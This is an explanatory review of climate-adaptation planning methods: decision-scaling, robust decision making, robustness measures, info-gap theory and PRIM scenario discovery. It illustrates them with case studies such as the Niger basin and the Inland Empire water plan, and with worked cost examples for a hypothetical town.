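One projection put reliability far below 95%. Brown and colleagues would not build for it, but they advise planners to keep the possibility in mind, watch how the climate develops, and check whether newer models still produce such a result. They also warn planners not to treat an unlikely event as impossible. In a later report to the US Defense Department, Brown and colleagues suggested that scientists check whether outlying models represent the local climate credibly, but said that methods for doing this still had to be developed.

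The advice to keep watch is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't include a trigger, an observation that would prompt the utility to act. The utility also faced a danger beyond the projected one, because the response function kept inflow variability and the clustering of dry years at their historical values. If dry years came in longer runs, reliability would be lower than the function shows, so Brown and colleagues suggest that managers also prepare for droughts lasting several years.

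### Break-even probabilities for the town

Brown and colleagues describe the Boston probabilities as favouring no action "by a wide margin", because a failing climate was much less likely than an acceptable one. Planning for the more likely state means acting only when the probability of failure exceeds 50%, which makes sense only if acting unnecessarily is as bad as failing to act when action was needed. The Boston example contains no costs, so it cannot show whether a failure probability of, say, 12% is low enough to justify not acting.

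A planner who knows the costs can calculate the break-even probability, at which two options are equally good. A remedy that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of needing it is greater than C ÷ L. If the remedy costs a twentieth of the loss, the break-even probability is 5%, so a 12% chance of failure is a good reason to buy it.

Suppose the town has ten climate projections and converts each one to a river flow with the formula f = 1 + 2p − 0.05T. The driest projection has 3.5 °C of warming and 6% less rain, so f = 1 − 0.12 − 0.175 = 0.705.

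| Warming | Change in rainfall | River flow (f) | Cheapest option that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | +8% | 1.035 | No action |
| 3.5 °C | +10% | 1.025 | No action |
| 2 °C | +6% | 1.020 | No action |
| 1.5 °C | +4% | 1.005 | No action |
| 3 °C | +5% | 0.950 | No action |
| 2.5 °C | +2% | 0.915 | No action |
| 4 °C | +3% | 0.860 | Storage |
| 3 °C | 0% | 0.850 | Storage |
| 2 °C | −3% | 0.840 | Storage |
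| 3.5 °C | −6% | 0.705 | Recycling |

The town needs no action in six of the projections, storage in three and recycling in one. As in Boston, the hottest projection isn't the most dangerous, because the river carries more water with 4 °C of warming and 3% more rain than with 2 °C of warming and 3% less rain.

Let storage cost 10, recycling 30 and a failure of supply 100, all in the same units. Call the probability of the climates that need storage s, and the probability of the climates that need recycling r. The expected losses are then:

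No action: 100 × (s + r)

Storage: 10 + 100 × r

Recycling: 30

Storage beats no action when 10 + 100r < 100s + 100r. Both options fail in the driest climates, so 100r cancels, leaving s > 0.10. Recycling beats storage when 30 < 10 + 100r, or r > 0.20. The break-even probabilities are therefore 10% for s and 20% for r. A climate too dry even for recycling would add the same loss to all three options and leave both figures unchanged.

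If each projection counts as a tenth, the storage climates have a probability s of 30% and the recycling climate has a probability r of 10%. The expected losses are 40 for no action, 20 for storage and 30 for recycling, so the town should build storage. The choice would change if s fell below 10% while r stayed at 10%, or if r rose above 20%. The town only needs to know whether each probability is above or below its break-even point.

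The best choice can depend as much on the cost of failure as on the weights given to the projections. If the ten projections still count equally, storage is best when a failure costs between about 33 and 200. Doing nothing is best below that range, and building the recycling plant is best above it. People who disagree about how bad a water shortage would be may therefore want different options even if they accept the same projections.

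Brown and colleagues would not take the calculation this far. They avoid expected values because they don't regard the share of model runs that produce a given climate as its true probability.

### Counting model runs

The usual objection to equal weighting is that the runs aren't independent. If several models share code that contains an error, counting their runs separately counts the error several times. A research centre that contributes five runs also gets five times the influence of a centre that contributes one, for reasons unrelated to the climate.

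The town can see how much this matters by changing how many votes the projections get:

| How the projections count | No action | Storage | Recycling | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equally | 40 | 20 | 30 | Storage |
| The three that need storage share one vote | 25 | 22.5 | 30 | Storage, narrowly |
| The six that need no action share one vote | 80 | 30 | 30 | Storage and recycling tie |
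| The driest is discarded | 33.3 | 10 | 30 | Storage |
| The driest gets three votes | 50 | 35 | 30 | Recycling |

Storage remains the best choice under most of these changes. If the three storage projections came from near-copies of one model, the case for building anything would be weak but still hold. Recycling would become the better choice only if the driest projection counted for more than 2.25 votes, so the town's engineers should look closely at whether that model is credible.

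In *Decision-scaling for Robust Planning and Policy under Climate Uncertainty*, Brown defends equal weights for climate projections on practical grounds. It is very hard to identify a best climate model, and the theoretical reasons for preferring one are often weak. He mentions an alternative by Tebaldi and colleagues that gives more weight to projections close to the ensemble average. That wouldn't correct for shared errors, because models with the same error tend to agree with one another.

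The more important defence is that Brown and colleagues use the numbers only as weights, to decide which of the risks from the stress test deserve attention. They don't claim that a climate with a weight of 15% has a 15% chance of occurring. Because they apply the weights last, everyone can see how each source of evidence affects the decision.

In Brown's experience, the first set of weights starts a discussion. Some stakeholders distrust artificial weather generated from historical records, while others distrust climate models and prefer the records. For the Great Lakes, he planned to compare projections with a 50,000-year simulation of an unchanged climate and another based on evidence of ancient climates. The participants would settle the final probabilities after discussing the strengths and weaknesses of each source.

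This defence is only a partial answer to the objection. Calling a number a weight doesn't reduce its influence on a decision that depends on it, and in the Boston example the low figure was the reason for taking no action. The method's advantage is that a sceptic can substitute other weights and see whether the decision changes, without rerunning the reservoir model.

Brown's group later moved away from simple counting. In the chapter *Decision Scaling (DS)*, Brown and colleagues call it a common mistake to assume that all projections are equally likely. In their work for Colorado Springs, they also studied the similarity between climate models, and report that how an analysis handles this similarity can affect a utility's adaptation decisions.

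In the report to the Defense Department, the estimated probability of unreliable supply for one water system was 26% when the analysts started from an informed prior and 35% when they started from a vague one. If the break-even probability for a new supply were 30%, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions.

### The Niger basin

The World Bank commissioned an early full application of decision-scaling to assess a programme of dams and other investments planned for the Niger River in West Africa. Brown says the assessment began with a workshop in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in May 2010. Representatives of the countries that share the river wanted more water for irrigation, more hydroelectricity, better navigation and enough flow to sustain the natural environment.

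The analysts asked the participants to set failure thresholds. Specific amounts, such as hectares of irrigable land or kilowatt-hours of electricity, meant little to them, so they agreed to accept a fall of less than 20% from the performance expected in today's climate. A relative threshold is easier to agree on, but it measures only the change caused by climate, so it wouldn't reveal that a scheme would provide too little water even today.

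The analysts then ran the basin authority's water model with average river flow varying from 10% above the historical level to 30% below it. Performance changed almost in proportion to flow, and basin-wide average temperature and precipitation gave a good estimate of flow. The analysts could therefore average the climate models' output over a large area, where the models are more credible, and skip downscaling.

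Finally, they applied the response function to 38 projections for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Most projections showed higher temperatures and slightly more rain. For most indicators, the most likely outcome was a fall of less than 20%, and Brown concluded that climate change posed a relatively small risk to the investments. The flows needed to sustain the environment were more at risk than hydroelectricity or navigation.

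Like the Boston example, the test kept the river's historical variability, so it could not show what longer droughts would do.

### American military bases

The US Defense Department funded a larger trial, which Brown and colleagues reported in 2016. They examined water supply, energy costs, fire risk and training at four installations: Fort Benning in Georgia, Fort Hood in Texas, the Air Force Academy in Colorado and Edwards Air Force Base in California. For the water analysis, they used California's Central Valley system instead of Edwards.

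The same stress had different effects in different places. For energy, the team simulated a standard mix of buildings with warming of 3 °C and 6 °C. At the Air Force Academy, where buildings need more heating than cooling, warming reduced energy costs. At Edwards, costs rose because cooling used more electricity. At Fort Benning and Fort Hood, total energy use on site hardly changed, but the buildings used more electricity and less gas.

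For training, the team worked out how many days a year would be too hot and humid for normal exercises under different combinations of temperature and humidity. They then plotted 36 climate model runs for 2050 and 2080 on the result. Commanders could see how much change each base could absorb before heat disrupted its training, and how much change the models projected.

The trial was mainly a risk assessment. Brown and colleagues gave little attention to options for adapting because, they say, time and money were limited. They also say that how to choose the best decision from this kind of information is underdeveloped and badly needs research. The work in Niger was a risk assessment too, and the Colorado Springs study did not compare investments. These studies applied the stress test in several real settings, but they provide much less evidence about how well decision-scaling helps people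 choose between options.

### Screening many projects

A full stress test takes time and specialist skill, so an organisation with hundreds of projects cannot run one for each. The decision tree that Ray and Brown wrote for the World Bank therefore stops the analysis as soon as climate turns out not to matter much. *Climate Risk Assessment* (Brown and Ray, 2016) adapts it into a four-stage manual for the Defense Department.

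The first stage is a checklist that removes activities the weather hardly affects, such as a personnel office, and those staff can easily change as conditions change, such as landscaping. In the second, an analyst judges whether climate matters compared with other uncertainties, such as population growth. Brown and Ray advise that a system with a life of ten years or less will rarely need further study, because natural variability outweighs climate change over that period. The remaining projects undergo a full stress test in the third stage. If the test reveals a serious risk, planners change the design in the fourth stage and test it again.

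After the stress test, the manual relies on judgement instead of a calculated probability. Analysts ask whether the climate that caused the failure has occurred before, whether scientific theory gives a reason to expect it, and whether credible projections include it. They then place the risk in a matrix of impact size against strength of evidence. A climate that appears in only a few model runs and never in the historical record gets the lowest probability rating, and one that appears in both the model runs and the record gets the highest.

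This avoids false precision, but it brings back a weakness of top-down analysis. A project can leave the process if the climates in which it would fail appear in no projection, historical record or evidence of ancient climates. If the projections cover only part of the possible range, as Stainforth and colleagues argued, a climate's absence from them is weak evidence of safety. The longer climate record helps, but it comes from a world with less greenhouse gas in the atmosphere.

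By 2016 the World Bank was using its version of the decision tree to meet a new internal requirement. CRIDA, the guide by Mendoza and colleagues, also starts with a stress test, but it asks planners to rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the size of the risk. It recommends a plan that can withstand more severe conditions where the risk is high and the evidence is good, and a plan that people can change later where the evidence is poor.

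## Robust decision making and the meaning of robustness

Most of the decision-scaling studies measured a risk but did not choose a response. Robust decision making (RDM), which grew out of RAND's work in the 1990s, starts from strategies. Analysts take one or more plans that people are already considering, often the official one, and simulate each in hundreds or thousands of futures. They work out what the bad results have in common, change the plan to address it, and run the test again. The goal is a robust strategy, which RAND's researchers usually define as one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures.

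RDM is partly an attempt to help people agree on an action without first agreeing on a forecast. In what Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act planning, the parties have to agree on a forecast before they act, so anyone who dislikes a policy can attack the forecast instead. Under RDM, a farmer who expects a wetter century and a hydrologist who expects a drier one can agree on a plan that serves them both without changing their expectations.

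The method also changes how analysts use computer models. In 1993 Steven Bankes, one of RDM's originators, distinguished two kinds of model. A consolidative model gathers the known facts into a single package that, once validated, can stand in for the real system. With an exploratory model, analysts work out what follows from many different sets of assumptions, treating none of them as the base case. The same reservoir program can be used either way. Running it thousands of times doesn't make it more accurate, because every run repeats any mistake in its equations.

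### The steps of an RDM study

The people who will make the decision, or live with it, begin by framing it. They list the uncertainties outside their control (X), the levers they can use (L), the relationships between actions and results (R), and the measures they will use to judge those results (M). RAND calls this list XLRM. For the town with three options for its water supply, X is rainfall and warming, L is the storage and the recycling plant, R is the formula for the river's flow, and M is the total cost, including the cost of running short.

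Analysts then run every strategy in every future and store the results. Choosing the futures can be harder than running them. Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, then used a search program to pick the most varied set. This gave them 1,611 futures, whose greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

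The third step is to find out where each strategy fails. Analysts usually give the stored runs to a statistical algorithm that looks for a short description of the conditions in which the strategy fails, such as "rainfall drops by a tenth and imports shrink". The idea comes partly from Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners using that method search a written plan for its load-bearing assumptions, the ones that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong, whereas RDM does the search by computer.

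Next, the decision-makers weigh the trade-offs, often by asking what they would have to believe to prefer one option to another. RAND's study of American terrorism insurance shows how this question can help. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions over thousands of model runs to see whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it. The result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and on the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay.

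The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee would be costly, assuming that Congress would pay none of the uninsured losses. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed that conclusion. They could show that the official estimate depended on an extreme assumption without predicting what Congress would do. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they were judging their own work.

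In the last step, analysts revise the strategy and test it again. The revised version is often adaptive, meaning it combines actions to take now with signs to watch for and further actions to take if those signs appear. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006) turned the cycle into a general procedure in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, and used it to design pollution controls for the twenty-first century. They started from a candidate strategy, found the groups of futures in which it did badly, and weighed the cost of hedging against those futures.

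The steps don't have to run in order. A failure found in the third step may show the participants that they left out an option or chose the wrong measure in the first, and they can go back and change it. The participants, not the computer, decide when to stop.

### The Inland Empire water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, is one of the best-documented cases. In the mid-2000s it served about 800,000 people and expected to add 300,000 by 2025. Just over half its water came from the local groundwater basin and about a third from imports. Its 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and to raise the use of recycled waste water more than sixfold, to about 86 million cubic metres a year. The plan did not account for climate change.

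RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) tests the plan in a model of the region's water supply, varying the climate, how well the agency meets its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain percolates into the aquifer, how climate change affects imports, and future costs. The National Center for Atmospheric Research supplied hundreds of artificial weather sequences that kept the variability of the local record but followed the trends in 21 global climate models.

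For each future, the researchers added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of shortages, which they priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. They expressed both as present values, which give later spending less weight than spending today. The plan failed if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, which is 20% more than the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held.

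The plan performed well when the climate stayed the same or became wetter. It failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures with declining rainfall. In one of those, the agency spent $3.4 billion on supply and $1.9 billion on shortages. Lempert and colleagues found that the failures mostly occurred when, at the same time, precipitation fell by 10% or more, percolation dropped by 3% or more, and the effects on imports were larger than the agency expected.

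The researchers then compared nine strategies. Five were static, with a schedule fixed for the whole simulation. These were the 2005 plan, three versions of it that each added particular measures, and one that added all the measures: faster recycling, more storage of surplus water for dry years, more groundwater replenishment, and greater efficiency. The other four were adaptive. Every five years the agency would compare its available supply with demand, and if the average surplus fell below a preset level, it would improve efficiency and capture more storm water.

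Allowing the existing plan to update in this way reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30, with no extra measures at the start. Adding recycling and dry-year storage at the start, and then updating, reduced them to 25. Adopting every measure immediately removed almost all of them. RAND estimated that early action would also save the agency money, because many local sources would cost less than imports. The drawback was that it would demand staff time and community goodwill, which the researchers couldn't price. They ranked the strategies by how hard each would be to carry out.

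The sources disagree about what the agency chose. Lempert and colleagues say it adopted the adaptive plan with extra recycling and dry-year storage, which had 25 failures. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008), a set of slides for a workshop on climate policy, says the analysis helped the agency decide on more investment in efficiency and on monitoring. Either way, managers could see from the count how much protection each increase in difficulty would add, and they did not choose the strategy with the fewest failures.

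The 120 failures in 200 futures do not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. Lempert and colleagues call the 200 cases statistically representative, but RAND's earlier summary says the researchers kept only futures in which precipitation declined. Including wetter futures would have lowered the share of failures. A total of $3.76 billion also counts the same as one of $5.3 billion.

Climate models had more influence here than they have in decision-scaling. The 21 models, all run with the same emission scenario, set the range of the test, in which winter precipitation changed by between −19% and +8% by 2030. The researchers did not test a fall of 30%. In that respect the study was top-down, although RDM allows analysts to test a wider range.

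### How the managers responded

RAND also studied how people reacted to the analysis. It held four workshops for the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members, and surveyed them during the sessions. In the first three, the researchers presented the same planning problem through traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and RDM. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the sessions as a basis for improving the method.

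The traditional scenarios came from a two-by-two grid that combined two climates, one slightly warmer and wetter and the other hotter and drier, with the agency either meeting or missing its goals. Shortages never occurred in the wetter climate. In the drier one, they occurred in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and in 42% if it didn't. These results gave the participants much of the information they needed and impressed on them the importance of meeting the goals.

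Their ratings, which Lempert summarises, show what RDM added and what it cost:

| Statement about the approach | Traditional scenarios | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

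The result in the last row is a serious problem for a method meant to help people with different views deliberate together. The second row is also surprising, because RDM's main purpose is to find ways to improve a plan. However, Lempert reports that the RDM results started a discussion of adaptive strategies, which the later analysis took up.

In the fourth workshop, the researchers presented the nine strategies. Afterwards, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than before, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% were more confident that the planners could manage the effects. Lempert concludes that researchers should present climate risks together with responses that would work.

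The rise in perceived likelihood deserves some caution, because a chart of 200 futures, all dry and more than half of them failures, may make failure look probable even when the researchers have assigned no probabilities. The workshops were also small and run by the people who had developed the method, and the surveys measured opinions, so the results don't show whether the agency made a better decision than it would have with simpler scenarios.

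Other water agencies have since taken up similar methods. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which runs the dry-year storage programme with the Inland Empire agency, has used them to stress-test its long-term plans since 2010. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an RDM analysis, completed in early 2020, that tested the district's 2015 plan and led to an initial design for monitoring when the plan should be adapted.

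### What "robust" means for the town

The Inland Empire researchers measured robustness by counting the futures in which costs stayed under a limit. There are several established measures, most of them older than RDM, and the choice of measure can decide which option looks best.

The worst-case measure, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks each option by its worst result. If C(d, w) is the cost of option d in future w, the planner chooses the option with the smallest value of

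max over w of C(d, w)

The regret measure, from the statistician Leonard Savage, ranks each option by its largest regret. In symbols, the regret of option d in future w is

R(d, w) = C(d, w) − min over all options of C(·, w)

The planner chooses the option whose largest R is smallest. A satisficing measure counts the futures in which an option is good enough, for example when it costs no more than a ceiling c. RDM studies most often use some form of this measure, with either costs or regrets.

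The town's three options show how far the measures can diverge. The costs are the same as before: 10 for storage, 30 for recycling and 100 for a failure of supply. The river's flow, f, sorts the possible futures into four kinds according to which options keep the town supplied:

| Option | f at or above 0.90 | f from 0.80 to 0.90 | f from 0.70 to 0.80 | f under 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
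| Storage | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 |
| Recycling | 30 | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Lowest cost available | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Subtracting the bottom row from each option's costs gives the regrets:

| Option | f at or above 0.90 | f from 0.80 to 0.90 | f from 0.70 to 0.80 | f under 0.70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| Storage | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Recycling | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

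Each measure then produces its own ranking:

| Measure | No action | Storage | Recycling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 100 | 110 | 130 | No action |
| Largest regret | 90 | 80 | 30 | Recycling |
| Average cost over the ten projections | 40 | 20 | 30 | Storage |
| Average cost over the four kinds of future | 75 | 60 | 55 | Recycling |
| Kinds of future costing 20 or less | 1 | 2 | 0 | Storage |
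| Kinds of future costing 50 or less | 1 | 2 | 3 | Recycling |

Depending on the measure of robustness, a consultant could show the town council, with correct arithmetic, that the robust choice was doing nothing, building storage or building the recycling plant. Calling an option robust is therefore meaningful only if the analyst names the measure.

A cautious measure can lead to doing nothing if the test includes futures in which every option fails. Here, the worst-case measure ranks no action best because all the options fail when f is under 0.70, and no action is then the cheapest, since the town has spent nothing on it. None of the ten projections gives so dry a river. If the town left such futures out of the test, the worst-case costs would be 100, 110 and 30, and recycling would rank best.

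Regret avoids this problem because it ignores losses that no option could have prevented. But it depends on which options are being compared. Suppose an engineer proposes a pipeline from a distant river. It would cost the town 200, or only 25 if f fell below 0.70, because the national government would then pay most of the bill. Hardly anyone would choose the pipeline, but adding it to the list lowers the best available cost in the driest futures to 25. The largest regrets become 90 for no action, 85 for storage, 105 for recycling and 200 for the pipeline. Storage now has the smallest maximum regret, although nothing about storage or recycling has changed.

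The two averages differ because they weight the futures differently. Six of the ten projections have a flow of 0.90 or more and none is under 0.70, but the average over four kinds of future gives each kind a quarter of the weight. As in Stainforth and colleagues' example of ice in clouds, the result of equal weighting depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities.

The result of the satisficing measure depends on the ceiling, which is another failure threshold. Recycling always costs at least 30, so it fails a ceiling of 20 in every future. With a ceiling of 50, it passes in more kinds of future than the other options do.

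RDM's originators advise participants to choose a measure of robustness when they frame the decision. They do not claim to have found the right one, and in practice they have used several. Lempert and Collins (2007) defined a robust strategy as one that gives up some performance under the best estimate to be less sensitive to errors in that estimate. They showed how the choice of strategy changes with the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate. For the town, the equivalent question is whether the chance of a flow between 0.70 and 0.80 exceeds 20%, the point at which recycling starts to beat storage.

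### When the measures disagree in practice

The town's figures are invented, but the same problem appears in real water systems. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is Robustness Really Robust?*, compared ways of operating Lake Como in northern Italy under climate change and found that the preferred policy depended on the definition of robustness.

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) examine four neighbouring water utilities in North Carolina. They recommend a satisficing measure with several requirements that the utilities' own stakeholders would set. A plan succeeds in a given future only if it meets every requirement, such as reliability, cost and how often the utility has to restrict water use. This measure is easier to explain to a water manager than regret, because it uses standards she already works to.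 The hard part is then setting those standards, as the Great Lakes study's working groups found with their coping zones.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) explained in *Robustness Metrics* why the measures disagree. They showed that calculating any of the measures involves three choices. The analyst first decides whether to use raw performance or convert it, for example into regrets or into passes and failures. She then decides whether to count all the futures, some of them, or only the worst. Finally, she decides how to combine the results into one number, such as an average or a measure of spread. Two measures that share most of these choices will usually rank the options similarly.

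How much robustness measures disagree also depends on the options. If one plan beats another by a similar amount in every future, almost any measure will rank it higher. The rankings change when one plan is better in some futures and worse in others, as with the town's storage and recycling plant. McPhail and colleagues tested this account on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of an Italian lake, and flood protection on a river modelled on the Rhine, and the results supported it.

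Their work suggests that an analyst can check whether the choice of measure matters by ranking the options by several measures. If the same option comes first each time, the choice doesn't matter. If the top option changes, she can ask the people responsible whether they care most about the worst outcome, the mistake they would most regret, or the number of futures in which they meet their obligations. They can answer without knowing anything about climate models.

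### Searching for plans with several objectives

An RDM study can compare only the strategies that someone has proposed. The Inland Empire researchers compared nine, and a better combination might not have been among them. A water utility also has several aims, and a single total cost can hide how a plan trades one against another.

Many-objective RDM addresses both problems by using a computer to search for candidate plans. Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Many Objective Robust Decision Making for Complex Environmental Systems Undergoing Change*, applying it to a Texan city that could get water through permanent rights, short-term leases and options to buy. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random plans, keeps the better ones, and recombines and alters them over many generations.

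With several objectives, there is usually no single best plan. The algorithm keeps every plan that no other plan beats on one objective without doing worse on another. For example, it might keep a cheap plan that is slightly less reliable than an expensive one. The analysts then test these plans in many futures, as in ordinary RDM. The decision-makers choose among them after seeing the trade-offs, so they don't have to decide in advance how much money a percentage point of reliability is worth.

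The original version searches for plans under one set of best-estimate assumptions and tests them in other futures only afterwards. The search may therefore discard a plan that is slightly worse under the best estimate but much better in other futures. In the town's case, a search for the lowest cost in futures with a flow above 0.90 would keep only "no action", so the analysts would never test storage or recycling.

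Later researchers therefore search in several futures at once. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) compared this variant with the original and with a third approach that makes robustness an objective of the search. They regard searching in several futures as a practical compromise between performing well in the expected future and being robust to others. The third approach needs far more computation and requires analysts to choose a measure of robustness before seeing any results.

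### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, defined robustness differently in a 2001 book. In his info-gap decision theory, the planner starts with a best guess and a result that she must achieve. She then asks how far reality could depart from the guess, in any direction, before an option no longer achieves the result. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a paper on planning methods, lists the theory alongside RDM and decision-scaling.

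Suppose the town takes the average of its ten projections, a flow of 0.92, as its best guess and will accept a cost of up to 50. The robustness of an option is the largest distance α for which the option costs no more than 50 at every flow between 0.92 − α and 0.92 + α. Doing nothing fails when the flow drops below 0.90, so its α is 0.02. Storage has an α of 0.12 and recycling has an α of 0.22, so recycling is the most robust. If the town will accept a cost of only 20, storage is the most robust. Recycling then has no robustness, because it costs 30 even when the guess is right.

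For this, the planner needs only a best guess and a model of the system, not probabilities or a list of futures. She can also see how much robustness she would lose by requiring a better result.

Moshe Sniedovich, an Australian mathematician, has been the theory's most persistent critic. He argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and elsewhere that info-gap explores only the neighbourhood of the best guess. Ben-Haim presents the theory as a method for severe uncertainty, when the guess may be badly wrong, and Sniedovich sees no reason why performance near a bad guess should be a good guide to performance across the full range of possibilities. He also regards the theory as a version of Wald's worst-case measure, applied within a region around the guess.

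A fourth option for the town illustrates the objection. A neighbouring town offers to sell it water cheaply, but only once the regional authority has declared a drought, which happens when the flow drops below 0.88. The town runs short below 0.90, so the contract fails between 0.88 and 0.90 and works at every other flow. None of the ten projections falls in that range. Info-gap still gives the contract a robustness of 0.02, the same as doing nothing, because it measures only the distance to the first failure.

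Ben-Haim and his supporters reply that info-gap places no limit on α, so the region around the guess can grow as large as the problem requires. They add that info-gap, unlike Wald's measure, doesn't require the planner to name a worst case in advance. They also say a planner can use a best guess without trusting it, since the purpose is to find out how wrong it could be without spoiling the decision.

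The reply works where results get steadily worse as the flow declines, as they do for the town's first three options. From any guess at or above 0.90, recycling can withstand the largest error and doing nothing the smallest, so a poor guess in that range doesn't change the ranking. The reply fails for the drought contract, because α stops growing at the first failure even if it has no limit in principle. Info-gap is therefore safest as a quick comparison of options whose performance declines steadily, and a planner who doubts her guess should repeat the calculation from several other guesses.

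Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied both info-gap and RDM to greenhouse gas policy, with sudden, irreversible climate change as one of the uncertainties. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. An info-gap analyst begins with a best estimate and works outward, while an RDM analyst begins with a wide range of futures and looks for those in which a policy performs poorly. The quality of an RDM study therefore depends on how well the analysts can identify those futures among thousands of model runs and describe them in terms a decision-maker can use.

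## How scenario discovery finds the conditions in which a plan fails

An analyst who has simulated a plan in a thousand futures has a table with a thousand rows. Each row gives the conditions in one future, such as the change in rainfall and the growth in demand, and records whether the plan succeeded or failed. With more than two or three columns of conditions, patterns are hard to find by eye. Scenario discovery is the step of an RDM study that searches this table statistically for a short description of the conditions in which the plan fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario in this sense as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

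### Scenarios written by hand

Most planning scenarios are written in meetings, where a group lists the uncertain factors, picks the two or so that it thinks matter most, and writes a story for each combination of their extremes. The two-by-two grid in the Inland Empire workshops is an example. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, who set out the standard version of scenario discovery in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), said that such stories capture decision-makers' imaginations and make contentious futures easier to consider. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of lecture notes, quotes them on this and adds that people often see the choice of stories as arbitrary or biased.

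Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, attribute part of the problem to the order of work. The group cuts a long list of factors down to a few drivers before anyone has calculated the factors' effects, so it may discard a combination that would have made the plan fail. Scenario discovery varies all the factors first and uses the results to shorten the list, so people with opposed interests don't have to agree beforehand on which drivers matter.

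Some of the arbitrariness remains, because people still choose the model, the factors, the ranges and the failure threshold. The search also produces only a list of numerical limits, which somebody has to turn into a story.

### Peeling a box

Analysts usually fill the table by Latin hypercube sampling. They divide each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs, draw one value from each slice, and combine the factors' values at random. This way, even a modest number of runs covers each factor's range evenly. Analysts then mark each run as a failure or a success.

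The search usually uses the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher designed it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) to find which combinations of inputs in any database go with unusually high or low values of an output. Lempert and colleagues later adapted it to tables of successes and failures.

PRIM starts with a box around all the runs, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each factor. With two factors, the box is a rectangle on a chart. The algorithm tests cutting a thin slice from either end of each factor's range, such as the 5% of runs with the most rain or the 5% with the most warming. It removes whichever slice leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.

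Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and that the wettest 50 runs include no failures while the hottest 50 include 25. Removing the wettest 50 leaves 200 failures in 950 runs, or 21.1%. Removing the hottest 50 leaves 175 failures in 950 runs, or 18.4%. Of these two slices, PRIM peels off the wettest because that leaves the higher failure rate, then repeats the comparison on the remaining 950 runs.

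The method is "patient" because each cut is small. If PRIM removes 5% of the remaining runs at a time, it needs about 36 cuts to get from 1,000 runs to 160, whereas an algorithm that halved the data would fall below 160 after three. A poor early cut therefore does little damage. But if the slices are very thin, the algorithm may trim the ends of a factor's range when the box should span all of it, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025).

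When the peeling stops, the algorithm tries pasting thin slices back on and keeps those that improve the box. Pasting can reverse an early cut that later cuts have made unnecessary. The analyst then looks through the sequence of boxes, from largest to smallest, and picks one. If many failures lie outside it, she can set aside the runs inside it and repeat the process on the rest to find a second box.

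The simple peeling rule goes wrong when a factor comes in categories, such as a choice of three emission scenarios. Dropping one category may remove a third of the runs and raise the share of failures more than any thin slice could. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides this gain by the number of runs removed, and it found better boxes than the simple rule in a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain factors and 20,000 runs. Software developers have adopted few of the many proposed changes to PRIM, but ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) report in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* that a new peeling rule from Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's work became the default in the most widely used package.

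### Coverage, density and a short description

Analysts judge a box by two fractions:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box holds 160 runs, of which 120 are failures. The box's coverage is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, and its density is 120 ÷ 160 = 75%. The other 80 failures happen under conditions outside the box, and the plan succeeds in 40 of the runs inside it.

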